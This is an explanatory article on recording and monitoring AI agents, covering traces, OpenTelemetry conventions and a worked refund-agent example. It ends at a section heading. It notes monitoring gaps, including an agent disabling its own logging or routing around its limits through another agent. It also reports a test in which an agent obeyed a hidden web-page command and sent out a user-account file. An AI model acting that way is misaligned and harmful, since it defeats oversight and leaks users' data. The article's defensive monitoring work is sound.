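# Real-time and retrospective observability of AI agents: events, metrics and their limits

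## What it means to observe an AI agent

The observability of an AI agent is how well people can use a system's records to work out what the agent did and why. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task in steps. The tools let it search a database, run a program or move money as well as produce text, and the result of each step helps determine the next. Since nobody approves every step in advance, the people responsible for an agent depend on records, which they can study while the agent is working or after it has finished.

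### Agents, harnesses and runs

The model interacts with the outside world only through a harness, the software that passes the model its context, executes its tool calls and enforces limits. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe the harness as the layer that supplies orchestration, constraints, observability and feedback loops. Their example is a software agent that must add a feature to a large code base, run the tests and submit the change for review. The harness orders the steps, validates the outputs and handles failures. A better harness can make the agent more reliable even if the model stays the same.

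A tool call is a request by the model that the harness execute something, such as a search, a command or a payment. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for the records that software emits, a call to a model either generates a response or requests a tool call. The harness then executes the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The harness is a natural place for engineers to keep records because every tool call passes through it. A check can also stop an action after the model requests it and before the harness executes it. If the agent starts a program, the harness has a record of the start, but not necessarily of everything the program then does.

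A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the start until the agent finishes or is terminated. Its transcript is the ordered record of the messages, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, and an observer has to check there to know if the agent succeeded.

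### Events, logs, spans, traces and metrics

Instrumentation is the code and sensors that make a system emit records about itself, and telemetry is all of those records. They take several forms. For example, an online shop might have a support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds, and that handles 10,000 runs a day with about 20 tool calls in each.

An event is a timestamped record that one thing happened, such as the payment service issuing a £60 refund on order 1042 at 14:03:22. A log is a timestamped message that a program writes as it runs, usually a line of text such as "refund accepted, order 1042". People also use the word for the whole file of such lines. According to OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, logs usually lack context, such as where a call came from. The example line, on its own, does not show which run requested the refund.

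Spans connect the operations in a run. Each span records one operation's start, end and parent operation, so the refund call becomes a span that began at 14:03:21, ended a second later and belongs to run 7731. Together, the linked spans of run 7731 form a trace, a tree with the whole run at the top and the model and tool calls beneath it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* propose standard names for these operations, such as "invoke_agent" for running an agent and "execute_tool" for running a tool. The conventions still had "development" status in April 2026, so different products may well name the same operation differently.

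A metric is a number computed from many events. If 1,000 of the shop's 200,000 daily tool calls return an error, the tool error rate is 0.5%. The rate is easy to compute and chart, but tracing the errors to a particular customer or order requires the underlying events.

### Observability in control theory and in software

The term "observability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, where the engineer Rudolf Kalman developed it from about 1960. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) defines a system's state as the least information about its past needed to predict how that past will affect the future. Inputs are the forces that act on the system, and outputs are whatever an observer can measure directly. Observability concerns whether the outputs are enough to infer the state, which by definition cannot be measured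 directly.

For a linear system whose coefficients do not change, Kalman writes

dx/dt = Fx + Gu, y = Hx

where x is the state (a list of n numbers), u the input and y the output. The matrix F describes how the state evolves, G how the inputs act on it, and H which parts of the state reach the instruments. The system is completely observable if there is no way to choose coordinates so that one group of state variables affects neither the other group nor the outputs. There is a test for this. Stack the rows of H, HF, HF² and so on up to HFⁿ⁻¹, and count how many are independent. The system is completely observable exactly when the count is n.

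A car on a straight road shows how the test works. Its state has two parts, position and velocity, and position changes at the rate of the velocity, so F has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the only instrument measures position, H is (1, 0) and HF is (0, 1). These two rows are independent, so the car is observable, and an observer can work out the velocity from how the position changes. If the only instrument is a speedometer, H is (0, 1) and HF is (0, 0). That leaves one independent row, so the car is not observable. Two cars that start ten kilometres apart and then drive identically will always produce the same speedometer readings, so no analysis of those readings can tell them apart.

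Kalman's *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968) describes outputs as "many-to-one functions of the state", meaning that different states can produce the same output. A related theorem in his 1963 paper shows that, for linear systems, experiments on inputs and outputs identify only the part of the system that the inputs can steer and the outputs reveal, leaving the rest almost entirely undetermined.

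Software engineers use the word "observability" more loosely. OpenTelemetry describes it as the ability to ask questions about a system from the outside without knowing its inner workings, including questions about unforeseen problems ("unknown unknowns"). An application is properly instrumented when its developers can troubleshoot an issue without adding more instrumentation. A system can be observable for one question and not for another, and with no matrix to test, engineers often find out which only when the question comes up. But they write the instrumentation themselves, so in effect they can choose H, which the car's observer may not be able to do.

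Kalman's warning about many-to-one outputs still applies to AI agents. The record "refund, £60, success" could describe a customer who returned the goods or one who kept them. Collecting more records of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases, but adding a field for the status of the return would.

Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes observability from monitoring by when someone has to choose the question. Monitoring compares predefined metrics with thresholds and raises an alert when a known failure condition occurs. Observability means having enough recorded context to answer questions that people think of only after the failure. The distinction is useful, though Honeycomb sells observability software and so has an interest in its further claim that AI systems require observability. An alert that fires when the tool error rate passes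 2% is monitoring. But suppose the shop's accountants find refunds they cannot explain and ask which runs issued a refund without first opening a return record. The shop can answer this new question only if its records preserve the sequence of calls.

### Judging a run while it happens and afterwards

For agents, the distinction between real-time monitoring and retrospective analysis matters at least as much. Real-time monitoring means judging a run from the records available so far, while someone can still stop it. Retrospective analysis means judging runs from stored records after they have ended. Either can be used to answer old questions or new ones. For example, a second language model that reads a live transcript may pick up a problem that no engineer wrote a rule for, and a retrospective search may apply the same fixed rule every night.

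Suppose the support agent requests a refund at its 17th tool call. A blocking check must pass before the harness executes an action, so it runs between the request and the payment. It can use the transcript up to that point and the details of the request, and it can still stop the payment. But the customer has to wait for the check, and a mistaken refusal denies them a refund they should have had.

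An alert during the run comes later on the scale. The refund may already have gone through by the time the alert fires. In that case, the person who receives it can see the result of the call but can no longer prevent the refund. They can still stop calls 18, 19 and 20 if they act quickly enough. If the run takes a minute and the person on duty takes five to open the alert, the run is already over, and monitoring designed to work in real time has become retrospective analysis in practice.

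A reviewer has the most evidence after the run has ended. They can read the whole transcript, compare it with thousands of others and use evidence that did not exist during the run, such as a complaint or a stocktake. By then it is too late to stop anything the agent did in that run, but staff may still recover lost money, and engineers can change the agent before it repeats the mistake.

Kalman's 1968 lectures draw a similar distinction between observability, the ability to infer a system's state at a given moment from later outputs, and constructibility, the ability to infer it from outputs up to that moment. (He notes that the older literature, beginning with his own work of 1960, had used "observability" for the second.) A continuous-time linear system with constant coefficients has both properties or neither, but in general a system can have one without the other. The parallel with agents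 is only an analogy, since Kalman was writing about equations and a reviewer of a finished run has records from both before and after the moment. Still, it illustrates that whether an observer can tell what happened depends on when they ask.

In practice, most of the judging seems to happen after the fact. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for keeping agents running reliably, describes current practice as fragmented and mostly post hoc, and argues that the field should move towards catching failures before they spread. That aim is reasonable, though an earlier judgement always rests on fewer records.

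### Why agents are harder to observe than ordinary services

In an ordinary service, program logic largely fixes the behaviour. An engineer can read the code and say which steps should follow a given request, so a missing step is suspicious. Large distributed systems also behave unpredictably at times, and tracing was developed partly to deal with that, but for agents variation is normal. Wang and colleagues point out that agents rely on probabilistic models, and that recent frameworks construct the workflow from the user's request and keep updating it as the task evolves. An agent might make 12 tool calls for one customer and 25 for another with the same problem, and handle both well. Whether a run took a usual or unusual path is therefore only weak evidence of whether something went wrong.

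An engineer also learns less from technical success. A refund tool returns "success" if the payment goes through, whether or not the customer was entitled to it. Wang and colleagues make the same point about whole tasks, noting that a coding agent's build can finish even though the program is full of bugs. They argue that conventional methods, which look for abnormal patterns in logs, are inadequate for faults such as a plan the model made up. This seems right for logs that contain only technical facts, but those methods would have more information to use if the log also included the return status.

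A mistake can also take effect some time after it occurs. An error in the plan can carry over into later steps before the agent has taken any action. Memory limits can cause delays too, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Many harnesses make room by dropping the oldest part, which may include an important instruction. The agent could then break a rule at step 30 that was in its context at step 1. The records would clearly show the bad action, but its cause would be the rule's absence from the context.

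Agents have one advantage for an observer in that they leave behind a lot of readable text. Unlike an ordinary payment service, an agent often writes out reasons for what it does, although these may not be the real reasons.

### The refund agent: a good run and a bad run

The shop's policy permits the agent to refund an order only after the warehouse has confirmed the return of the goods. Suppose the agent breaks this policy in about one run in 10,000. (All of the shop's figures are hypothetical.) With 10,000 runs a day, that means an average of one unauthorised refund a day, somewhere among 200,000 tool calls. If the runs are independent, the chance of a day with none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, and about 26% of days will have two or more. A single day without a bad refund is therefore very weak evidence that the agent has improved. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen runs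 a day should expect to find a bad one about every hundred days.

Two runs begin with the same message from a customer who has returned a pair of headphones and wants a refund. She also wants to change the delivery address on a later purchase and has a question about a warranty, so the agent needs 20 calls.

| Stage | Good run | Bad run |
|---|---|---|
| Calls 1–3 | The agent finds her account and two past orders: 1042 (headphones, £60) and 1024 (a tablet, £600) | The same |
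| Call 4 | The agent opens the return record, which confirms that the headphones have arrived | The same |
| Working note after call 4 | "Return confirmed, order 1042" | "Return confirmed, order 1024" |
| Calls 5–16 | The agent changes the address and looks up the warranty | The same, in a different order |
| Call 17 | The agent requests a refund of £60 on order 1042; the tool returns "success" | The agent requests a refund of £600 on order 1024; the tool returns "success" |
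| Calls 18–20 | The agent writes to the customer that her refund is on its way and closes the case | The same |
| Outcome | She has the £60 that the shop owed her | She has £600 and the tablet, and the shop still owes her £60 |

Both requests pass the refund tool's checks that the order exists and that the amount does not exceed what the customer paid. Both runs finish without errors, take about as long as usual and end with a closed case, so alerts on error rate, duration or unfinished runs would not fire. The customer in the bad run has no strong reason to complain.

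A blocking check at call 17 could have caught the mistake by comparing the refund request, which lists the tablet, with the return record opened at call 4, which lists the headphones. But an engineer would have had to think of that comparison beforehand. An alert triggered by any refund above £500 would have come straight after call 17, too late to stop the payment but perhaps early enough for staff to reverse it.

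If the shop has neither, the first sign of trouble may come weeks later, when a stocktake shows that a refunded tablet never came back to the warehouse. An engineer can then follow the trace from the refund to run 7902, find call 17, and see that the agent refunded the wrong order. If the trace includes the text of the messages, she can also find the note after call 4 and see where the order number changed. But recording that text is opt-in under the OpenTelemetry conventions, so a system can follow the standard without it, and she would then have to guess why the agent made the mistake.

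## What an agent system should record

An engineer who traces the £600 refund to run 7902 can explain it only if the system kept the agent's note. Someone had to decide before the run whether to keep such notes, and every other kind of event requires the same decision. The table lists the events of a run in order, with the most important fields for each and a question that nobody can answer without them.

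| Event | Fields that matter | A question that needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Run start | Agent, model, prompt and tool versions; who asked for the run; on whose authority the agent acts | Did the bad refunds begin with Tuesday's new prompt? |
| Model call | Model requested and model that answered; settings; tokens in and out; why the model stopped; the text it received | Was the returns policy still in the context when the agent asked for the refund? |
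| Plan | Intended steps and tools; each later revision | Did the agent intend a refund from the outset, or only after reading something? |
| Tool request | Tool, arguments and call identifier | Which order did the agent ask to refund? |
| Permission decision | Allowed or denied; the rule and its version; what the rule compared | Did a check pass this refund, or did no check run? |
| Tool result | Call identifier; status or error; content; duration | What had the agent learned about the return before it acted? |
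| Memory read or write | The item and its text; the run that wrote it | Which later runs relied on a false note? |
| Handoff to another agent | Sender and receiver; the instructions and authority passed on | Which agent decided on the refund? |
| Human approval | Who decided, what they saw, what they decided and when | Did the manager approve £60 or £600? |
| External side effect | The affected system's own identifier; the amount or change; the call that caused it | Did the money move, and how many times? |
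| Outcome | The final state of affairs; who checked it and when | Did the shop get the goods back? |

Every event also needs a timestamp, the identifier of its run and the identifier of the step that led to it, so that engineers can link the records. Few runs contain all eleven kinds of event. The support agent, for instance, may never hand anything to another agent.

### Versions and authority

The record of each run should include the versions of the prompt, the tools and the model. Suppose a shop's agent goes from issuing one unauthorised refund a day to three. The shop may have changed the prompt or the refund tool that week, or the provider may have changed the model. Without a record of the versions, engineers can only guess which change to undo.

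An agent system should record both the model it requested and the model that answered. OpenTelemetry has a separate field for each, such as "gpt-4" for the request and "gpt-4-0613" for the response. It also warns that the recorded provider may differ from the real one, because many services accept requests in the same format and some pass them on to other companies' models.

For prompts, a version number works if everybody remembers to update it. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, is safer because it changes whenever the text does. Tool descriptions also need a version number or hash. A model chooses among tools partly based on their descriptions, so rewording a description can change what the agent does even if the tool's code stays the same.

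A refund also involves at least three identities: the customer who asked for it, the agent that submitted it, and the account whose permissions the payment service checked. If every run uses one shared account, the payment service's log shows the same actor for all 10,000 daily runs. That log alone cannot show whether the customer in the conversation owned the order.

Some products record the user's identity with every event. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the security team at the software company Elastic monitors two Anthropic agents: Claude Code, which writes software, and Cowork, which does more general office work. Every event from either agent includes the user's email address, the organisation and the session. By contrast, the agent spans that OpenTelemetry had defined by April 2026 have fields for the agent's name, identifier and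 version, but none for the person on whose authority it acts, so a team that follows the standard has to add that field itself.

### Model calls, plans and permission decisions

The reason a model stopped is a small field that can explain a lot. If the value is "stop", the model finished its reply. If it is "length", the reply ran into the token limit, and the missing end may have contained a condition such as "only if the goods have arrived". (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write text.)

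An agent's plan is useful mainly for comparison with what the agent then does. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) presents a platform for observing agents in which a plan event lists the tools and web addresses the agent intends to use. The platform later sorts the tools into those the agent planned and used, those it used without planning to, and those it planned but never used. A mismatch is only a reason to look closer, because an agent may be right to depart from its plan, for example by dropping a planned refund after learning that the goods never arrived.

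Each permission decision should be recorded as its own event because "allowed" can mean several things. According to Anthropic, Cowork's records show whether the user approved an action, the user rejected it, or the agent went ahead automatically under existing permissions. The shop should also distinguish a refund that passed a check from one that no check covered. Both end in a payment, but if the refund was a mistake, the shop needs to improve an existing rule in the first case and add a new one in the second.

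### Requests, results and silence

An agent system should record a tool call's request and result separately, because it can write a combined record only when the call ends. If the system uses combined records and the harness crashes while waiting for the payment service, there is no record that the agent asked for a refund. OpenTelemetry spans usually have the same weakness, since most programs export a span only after it has finished.

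*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), a logging framework for agents, avoids the problem by recording one event when an operation starts and another when it completes or fails. Suppose the shop's log has 3,000 refund requests for one day and 2,994 results. Staff then know that they have six refunds to check with the payment service. If the shop logged only completed calls, those six would not appear in the log at all.

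Timeouts show why the side effect also needs its own event. A timeout means that the harness stopped waiting for an answer, but the payment service may still have issued the refund and only its reply been lost. If the harness tries again, the customer could receive £60 twice. Separate events would reveal the duplicate refund by recording two requests, one timeout, one success and two payments, whereas a log of only the final success would show one ordinary refund.

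An agent system should record refused requests, even though no action follows. An agent that asks for a forbidden refund twelve times, changing the amount slightly each time, is behaving very differently from one that never asks, although neither moves any money. Engineers also need these records to find out how often a check blocks refunds that customers were entitled to. Sometimes the agent itself turns the customer down without requesting a refund, so the outcome event needs a field for the reason.

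A lack of activity is hard to record because a program that has stopped running cannot report that it has stopped. While it is running, it can send heartbeats, which are short messages sent at fixed intervals. The system that receives them then has to record when they stop, for example by writing "heartbeat missing" after 30 seconds without one. Without heartbeats, an hour with no refund events could mean that nobody asked for a refund or that the telemetry had broken, and the two look the same on a chart.

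### Memory, other agents and people

An agent's memory includes the notes it makes during a run and anything it saves for later runs. If it mistakenly saves "this customer may have refunds without returns", every later run that reads the note may act on it. An engineer who finds the mistake needs to know which run wrote the note and which runs have read it.

An agent system should also record when text is removed from the model's context. Some harnesses replace the oldest part of a long conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. One of Anthropic's add-ins can export traces in which compaction has its own span, alongside the prompt, the model calls and the tool executions. If the harness also keeps the summary, an engineer can check whether it still includes a particular instruction.

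A handoff between agents can also hide a mistake. If the support agent wrongly tells a billing agent to refund £600 on order 1024, the billing agent's records will show that it carried out a clear instruction correctly. The handoff event should therefore include the full text of the instruction. It should also record the receiving agent's permissions, because the support agent could get round its own limits by handing work to a billing agent with wider permissions.

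A record that "the manager approved call 17" is of limited use unless it includes what the manager saw. If call 17 refunded £600 for a tablet but the manager saw only "Refund for returned headphones?", the manager did not knowingly approve that refund. It is also worth recording how long the manager took to answer, because an answer within two seconds would suggest, though not prove, that nobody looked up the order.

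The last two events usually come from outside the agent. The payment service is the best source on whether money moved, and the warehouse on whether the goods came back. The warehouse may not be able to confirm this for weeks, so the shop should record the outcome as "unknown" at the end of the run and add the answer when it arrives. Run 7902 would count as a success if success only required the case to be closed.

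### The refund agent's bad run as records

Here is run 7902 again, reduced to the ten records that matter most.

| No. | Time | Event | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:20:04 | Run start | Agent version 3.2; prompt version 41; refund tool version 7; customer C-318; shared account "support-refunds" |
| 2 | 15:20:13 | Tool request | Call 4; open return record; order 1042 |
| 3 | 15:20:14 | Tool result | Call 4; success; order 1042, headphones received |
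| 4 | 15:20:16 | Memory write | "Return confirmed, order 1024"; based on call 4 |
| 5 | 15:20:49 | Tool request | Call 17; issue refund; order 1024; £600 |
| 6 | 15:20:49 | Permission decision | Call 17; allowed; rule "order exists, amount within price paid", version 5 |
| 7 | 15:20:50 | External side effect | From the payment service: refund R-5567; order 1024; £600; call 17 |
| 8 | 15:20:50 | Tool result | Call 17; success |
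| 9 | 15:20:58 | Outcome | Case closed; goods for refund R-5567 unknown |
| 10 | 23 days later | Outcome | From the warehouse: tablet from order 1024 never returned |

The mistake happened between records 3 and 4, so the engineer can rule out the warehouse system. Record 6 identifies the rule that allowed the payment without requiring a check of the return. The wrong note and the incomplete rule are separate faults, so the shop could fix the rule even if it never learned why the model swapped the digits.

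The records also allow a general search for refunds where no earlier result in the same run confirms that the same order was returned. For this search, records 3 and 5 must store the order number in a separate field. If the number appears only inside a sentence, a program has to extract it and will sometimes get it wrong.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If the shop invented its own names for all these fields, software from other companies would not recognise them. The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI provide standard names and grade each field, from required to opt-in. A program leaves out an opt-in field unless someone switches it on.

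Under these conventions, the top span of run 7902 would be named "invoke_agent" followed by the agent's name. It would have a child span for each model call, named after the operation and the model, and one for each tool call, such as "execute_tool issue_refund". Another span covers retrieval, when an agent searches a store of documents. Version 1.41 of the conventions added "invoke_workflow" for workflows, which can involve several agents, according to a list of changes by the database company Greptime (2026).

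The conventions also name metrics for token use and duration. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* lists the total duration of an operation, the wait for the first piece of a reply and the time for each later piece. Token counts also appear on the model spans. The input count should already include tokens that the provider read from a cache (text it had processed before), so a cost report that adds cached tokens to the input count will count them twice.

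OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often long and may be sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. A team that wants the text can record it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for settings such as testing environments. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference on the span. It has not yet documented a common way to write that reference.

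The refund agent's good and bad runs would look the same in the default record. In both, the span for call 17 would show that a tool named "issue_refund" ran for about a second without an error. The shop could add the order number and the amount as custom fields without storing the customer's messages. That would be enough to find the wrong refund, but not to explain why it happened.

In April 2026, the standard had eight operation names, but none for permission decisions, memory writes or human approvals. Programs have to use their own names for these.

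The conventions are also unfinished. The official overview, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, gives the whole set "Development" status, which had not changed when Greptime wrote in May. The project then moved the conventions to their own repository, which Ecosyste.ms (2026), a directory of open-source software, dates to 5 May. The project no longer maintains the old page, according to *Moved*, OpenTelemetry's notice at that address. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. Some secondary sites have nevertheless treated the conventions as stable. Business Tech Navigator, for example, writes of a "release" and lists a tool-status field that the official tool span of April did not have.

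The status has practical consequences. Greptime reports that version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A chart that filters on the old name would show no data and no error message. OpenTelemetry has asked existing software to keep emitting the older names by default during the transition, so two programs in the same company may use different names for the same thing. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*, the documentation for its model gateway, cites the conventions but puts the provider's name in a third field, "gen_ai.model.provider". It therefore makes sense to record the version of the conventions alongside the data.

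Vendors are adopting the conventions anyway. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta of trace export that follows them. In November, Daws's *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (2026) reported another destination for those traces.

### Where to emit the records

The same refund looks different from the agent's own code, from a gateway and from the operating system.

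The agent's own code, including the harness, is the only one of the three with direct access to the prompt version, the plan and the note after call 4. Instrumenting it can take little work. AgentTrace, for example, wraps an agent's functions at runtime, so developers don't have to add a logging line to each one. But logging at this level doesn't capture everything done by programs the agent starts, such as which files a script opens. Agent frameworks also change often, so developers have to keep updating the logging code. An agent that can edit its own harness could also alter the records or turn off logging.

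A gateway is a server through which agents send their calls to models or tools. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a gateway that logs each tool call with the identity behind it and a status such as "completed", "error" or "denied by policy". It logs calls from every agent in the same way, including uninstrumented scripts. A gateway is also a good place for a blocking check, because the call has to wait there.

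A gateway logs only what passes through it. If the support agent has its own password for the payment service, it can issue a refund that the gateway doesn't record. To prevent this, the shop would have to give that password only to the gateway. The gateway also can't log work done on the agent's own machine. Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness* gives the example of finding which command took up 60% of an agent's time, which requires records from both the gateway and the harness. Records can also lack context, such as the user's identity, which Cloudflare's gateway can attach only if the calling program sends it. Snowflake and Cloudflare are describing their own products, and neither reports how many calls its gateway misses in practice.

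The third option is to watch from the operating system and the network. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of an operating system. One program reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the encryption library handles them as plain text. Another records when the agent starts a program, opens a file or makes a network connection. AgentSight links the two streams by tracking which program started which, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and matching file names, addresses and commands in the reply with those in the action. A second language model then assesses whether the combined record looks suspicious.

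The advantage is that an agent cannot escape this monitoring simply by starting another program. In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to build software whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command, read a file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score. In two other cases, AgentSight revealed an agent repeating the same faulty search and six agents delaying one another over locked files. These cases show what the method can reveal, but with one attack and no count of false alarms, they provide little evidence of how reliably it would work on thousands of ordinary runs.

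Zheng and colleagues also measured how much AgentSight slowed three programming tasks, running each task three times with it and three times without. The tasks took 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% longer with AgentSight, an average of 2.9%. The overhead is probably small, but three runs are too few to be confident about the exact figures, since an agent can take different steps each time.

They describe the operating system as a tamper-proof place to observe from. That seems too strong, because an agent with administrator rights might be able to stop the monitoring. The method also needs access to the computer the agent runs on, which a customer of a hosted service may not have, and it cannot follow an action onto someone else's computer. The support agent starts no programs and mostly calls remote services, so the operating system would show a connection to the payment service in both the good run and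 the bad run. The decrypted messages would show the order number, but the harness already has that.

AgentSight's approach is much more useful for a coding agent that can run any command. For the refund agent, the shop would do better to get the note and the versions from the harness, the request and the permission decision from a gateway, and the payment from the payment service. The shop can also compare these sources. If the payment service has a refund that matches no request in the harness, either the harness lost a record or someone used the agent's account outside the harness.

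### Two published schemas: AgentTrace and BekchiAI

A schema is a fixed description of which records exist and which fields each one has. The AgentTrace schema (AlSayyad and colleagues) sorts events by the part of the agent they describe. Operational events cover the agent's function calls, cognitive events cover prompts, replies and any reasoning text, and contextual events cover databases, files and outside services. All three types share a set of outer fields for the agent's name, the time and the identifiers that link the records. The BekchiAI schema (Toruk) instead sorts events by what happened. Its categories are the start of a session, a response from a model or tool, the opening of a web address by the agent, a denial under a rule, and the outcome of the session.

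Toruk's scheme better fits the questions the shop would ask. To find how many refunds a rule denied, the shop would count one type of event, whereas in AgentTrace it would have to look for the denials among the function calls. But AgentTrace has an obvious place for the agent's note, provided the model marks off its reasoning in a way the software can recognise. Neither paper lists a separate event for human approval.

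BekchiAI creates a "denied" event when a record reaches the platform and matches a blocking rule. The record can arrive after the action it describes, so unless the agent waits for the platform's answer, the event shows only that a rule should have stopped the action. Toruk calls the result an audit of prevented actions, but some of those actions may have gone ahead. The platform's stop button has a similar limitation, which Toruk acknowledges. The agent regularly checks the platform for commands and applies them itself, so an agent that cannot reach the platform cannot receive the order to stop.

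Neither paper shows how well its schema works. AlSayyad and colleagues argue that overhead is low because a successful call usually produces only two events and the software exports them in batches, but they report no measurement and no evaluation. Toruk reports many figures, but nearly all of them are about models. Four models each attempted 2,057 tasks, with overall accuracy between 71% and 88%, while the platform counted their calls and tokens. The token counts were useful because they showed that one model used 10.1 million tokens to reach 86% accuracy while another used 5.4 million to reach 82%. Toruk also reports stopping a running agent remotely before its next-but-one request for commands. It gives no figure for overhead or for how many faults the platform would catch.

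Run 7902 would be a hard test for both. BekchiAI's comparison of plan and action would not flag an error, because the agent planned to use the refund tool and used it. An engineer could still compare the order numbers, because the tool-call event includes the arguments. AgentTrace records a summary of the arguments, so whether the order number is kept depends on how the software writes that summary.

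## How records are linked, sampled, stored and lost

An event passes through several systems before an engineer reads it. The program that emits it attaches identifiers, holds it in memory for a few seconds and sends it to a store. The store may shorten the event and usually deletes it eventually. At each stage, the event can disappear or become separated from its run.

### Passing a trace identifier between agents and tools

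Suppose the shop replaces its support agent with four agents. One talks to the customer, and the others handle returns, billing and deliveries. Each runs on its own machine and emits its own spans. A trace store can assemble the spans into one trace only if they share a trace identifier, so each agent must pass the identifier on whenever it calls another agent or a tool.

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a specification from the consortium that sets standards for the web, defines a common way to do this. The caller adds a line called "traceparent" to its request, for example:

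00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01

The first two digits give the format version. The next 32 are the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole run, and the 16 after that identify the caller's current span. The last two hold flags, and the only one in use shows whether the caller may have recorded the request. When the billing agent receives this line, it copies the trace identifier onto its own span and records the caller's span as the parent. When it calls the payment service, it sends the same trace identifier but replaces the caller's span identifier with its own. The store can build the tree afterwards, so each program needs to identify only the span that called it.

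If the line is missing or damaged, the billing agent starts a new trace and no error appears. The trace store then has two traces, one that stops at a handoff and one that begins with a refund nobody seems to have requested. Some services also restart traces on purpose when a request crosses a company's boundary, because the identifier would let outsiders link requests to each other. W3C forbids personal information in these fields, so the shop has to keep the customer's identity in the run-start event.

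The specification covers web requests, so agent protocols need their own rule for where to put the line. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such calls, which carries the line in a metadata field. Traces would break if one program called the line "traceparent" and another added a prefix, according to a proposal from the MCP project, so the July 2026 revision sets a single name. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, a trace can now follow a tool call from the application through the tool's server to whatever that server calls next. Every program on the way must still pass the line on. The revision also removes the session identifier that used to accompany requests to remote servers, so a team that grouped its log entries by session needs another way to link them.

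Practice varies more when one agent calls another. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent delegate a task to another agent. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* describes an agent framework that sends the traceparent line with each A2A call. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension that lets one agent's trace nest inside another's, but only if both agents support it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can put the trace context in the message itself and restore it on receipt. The tool also records a message identifier at both ends, so an engineer could still match the two records if the context were lost.

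*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that help engineers who run large computer systems but do not yet pass trace context to one another. If an engineer asks about costs, an orchestrator splits up the question, three agents find, match and query the data, a fourth draws charts and a fifth recommends which traces to keep. Each instrumented agent writes its own log, so following one request means joining several logs. Siddharth and colleagues acknowledge that passing the trace context over A2A would let engineers follow a request directly. Their list of five instrumented agents omits the one that finds the data schemas, so even the joined logs would probably have a gap at that step.

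Without a shared identifier, an engineer has to join logs by time and content. If each of the shop's 10,000 daily runs included one handoff to the billing agent, there would be a handoff every 8.6 seconds on average. If she allowed five seconds either way for delays and inaccurate clocks, she would find the right handoff and, on average, about 1.2 unrelated ones. She could narrow the search by order number, but run 7902 refunded order 1024 instead of 1042, so a search for 1042 would miss the refund.

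### Putting events in order

Timestamps can put records from different machines in the wrong order because the machines' clocks may disagree. In run 7902, the harness recorded the refund request at 15:20:49 and the payment service recorded the refund at 15:20:50. If the payment service's clock had been two seconds slow, it would have stamped the refund 15:20:48, one second before the request. An engineer might then conclude that the money moved before any check took place, and look for a security hole that doesn't exist.

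Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defines order without using clocks. His relation "happened before" has three rules:

1. If two events occur in the same process, the one that comes first in that process happened before the other.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

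The harness sent the request before the payment service received it, and the service received it before issuing the refund. The refund therefore came after the request, even if the timestamps put it earlier.

Two events are concurrent if the rules do not connect them in either direction. Suppose a warehouse clerk corrects the return record for order 1042 at about the time the billing agent issues a refund. If no message passes between the two systems, neither event could have affected the other, and the messages cannot establish which came first. Timestamps may still show the order if the clocks' error is small enough. For example, if the two clocks never differ by more than a tenth of a second, events with timestamps a full second apart must have occurred in the order shown. Lamport derives a limit on how far apart synchronised clocks can drift, but a shop may not know how closely another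 company synchronises its clocks.

Lamport also describes logical clocks, which number events in an order consistent with the rules. Each process keeps a counter and increases it between events. Every message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. If the support agent sends a handoff at count 8 and the billing agent's counter is at 3, the billing agent records the receipt as 9 or higher. An event that happened before another always has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened before another, so events numbered 5 and 9 in different logs may be concurrent.

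Traces normally have no such counter, but their parent links preserve some of the order, because a child operation starts after its parent has started. When two children of the same parent run on different machines, timestamps may be the only evidence of their order, unless the tool requests also identify the earlier result that led to them.

### Records that are lost or duplicated on the way

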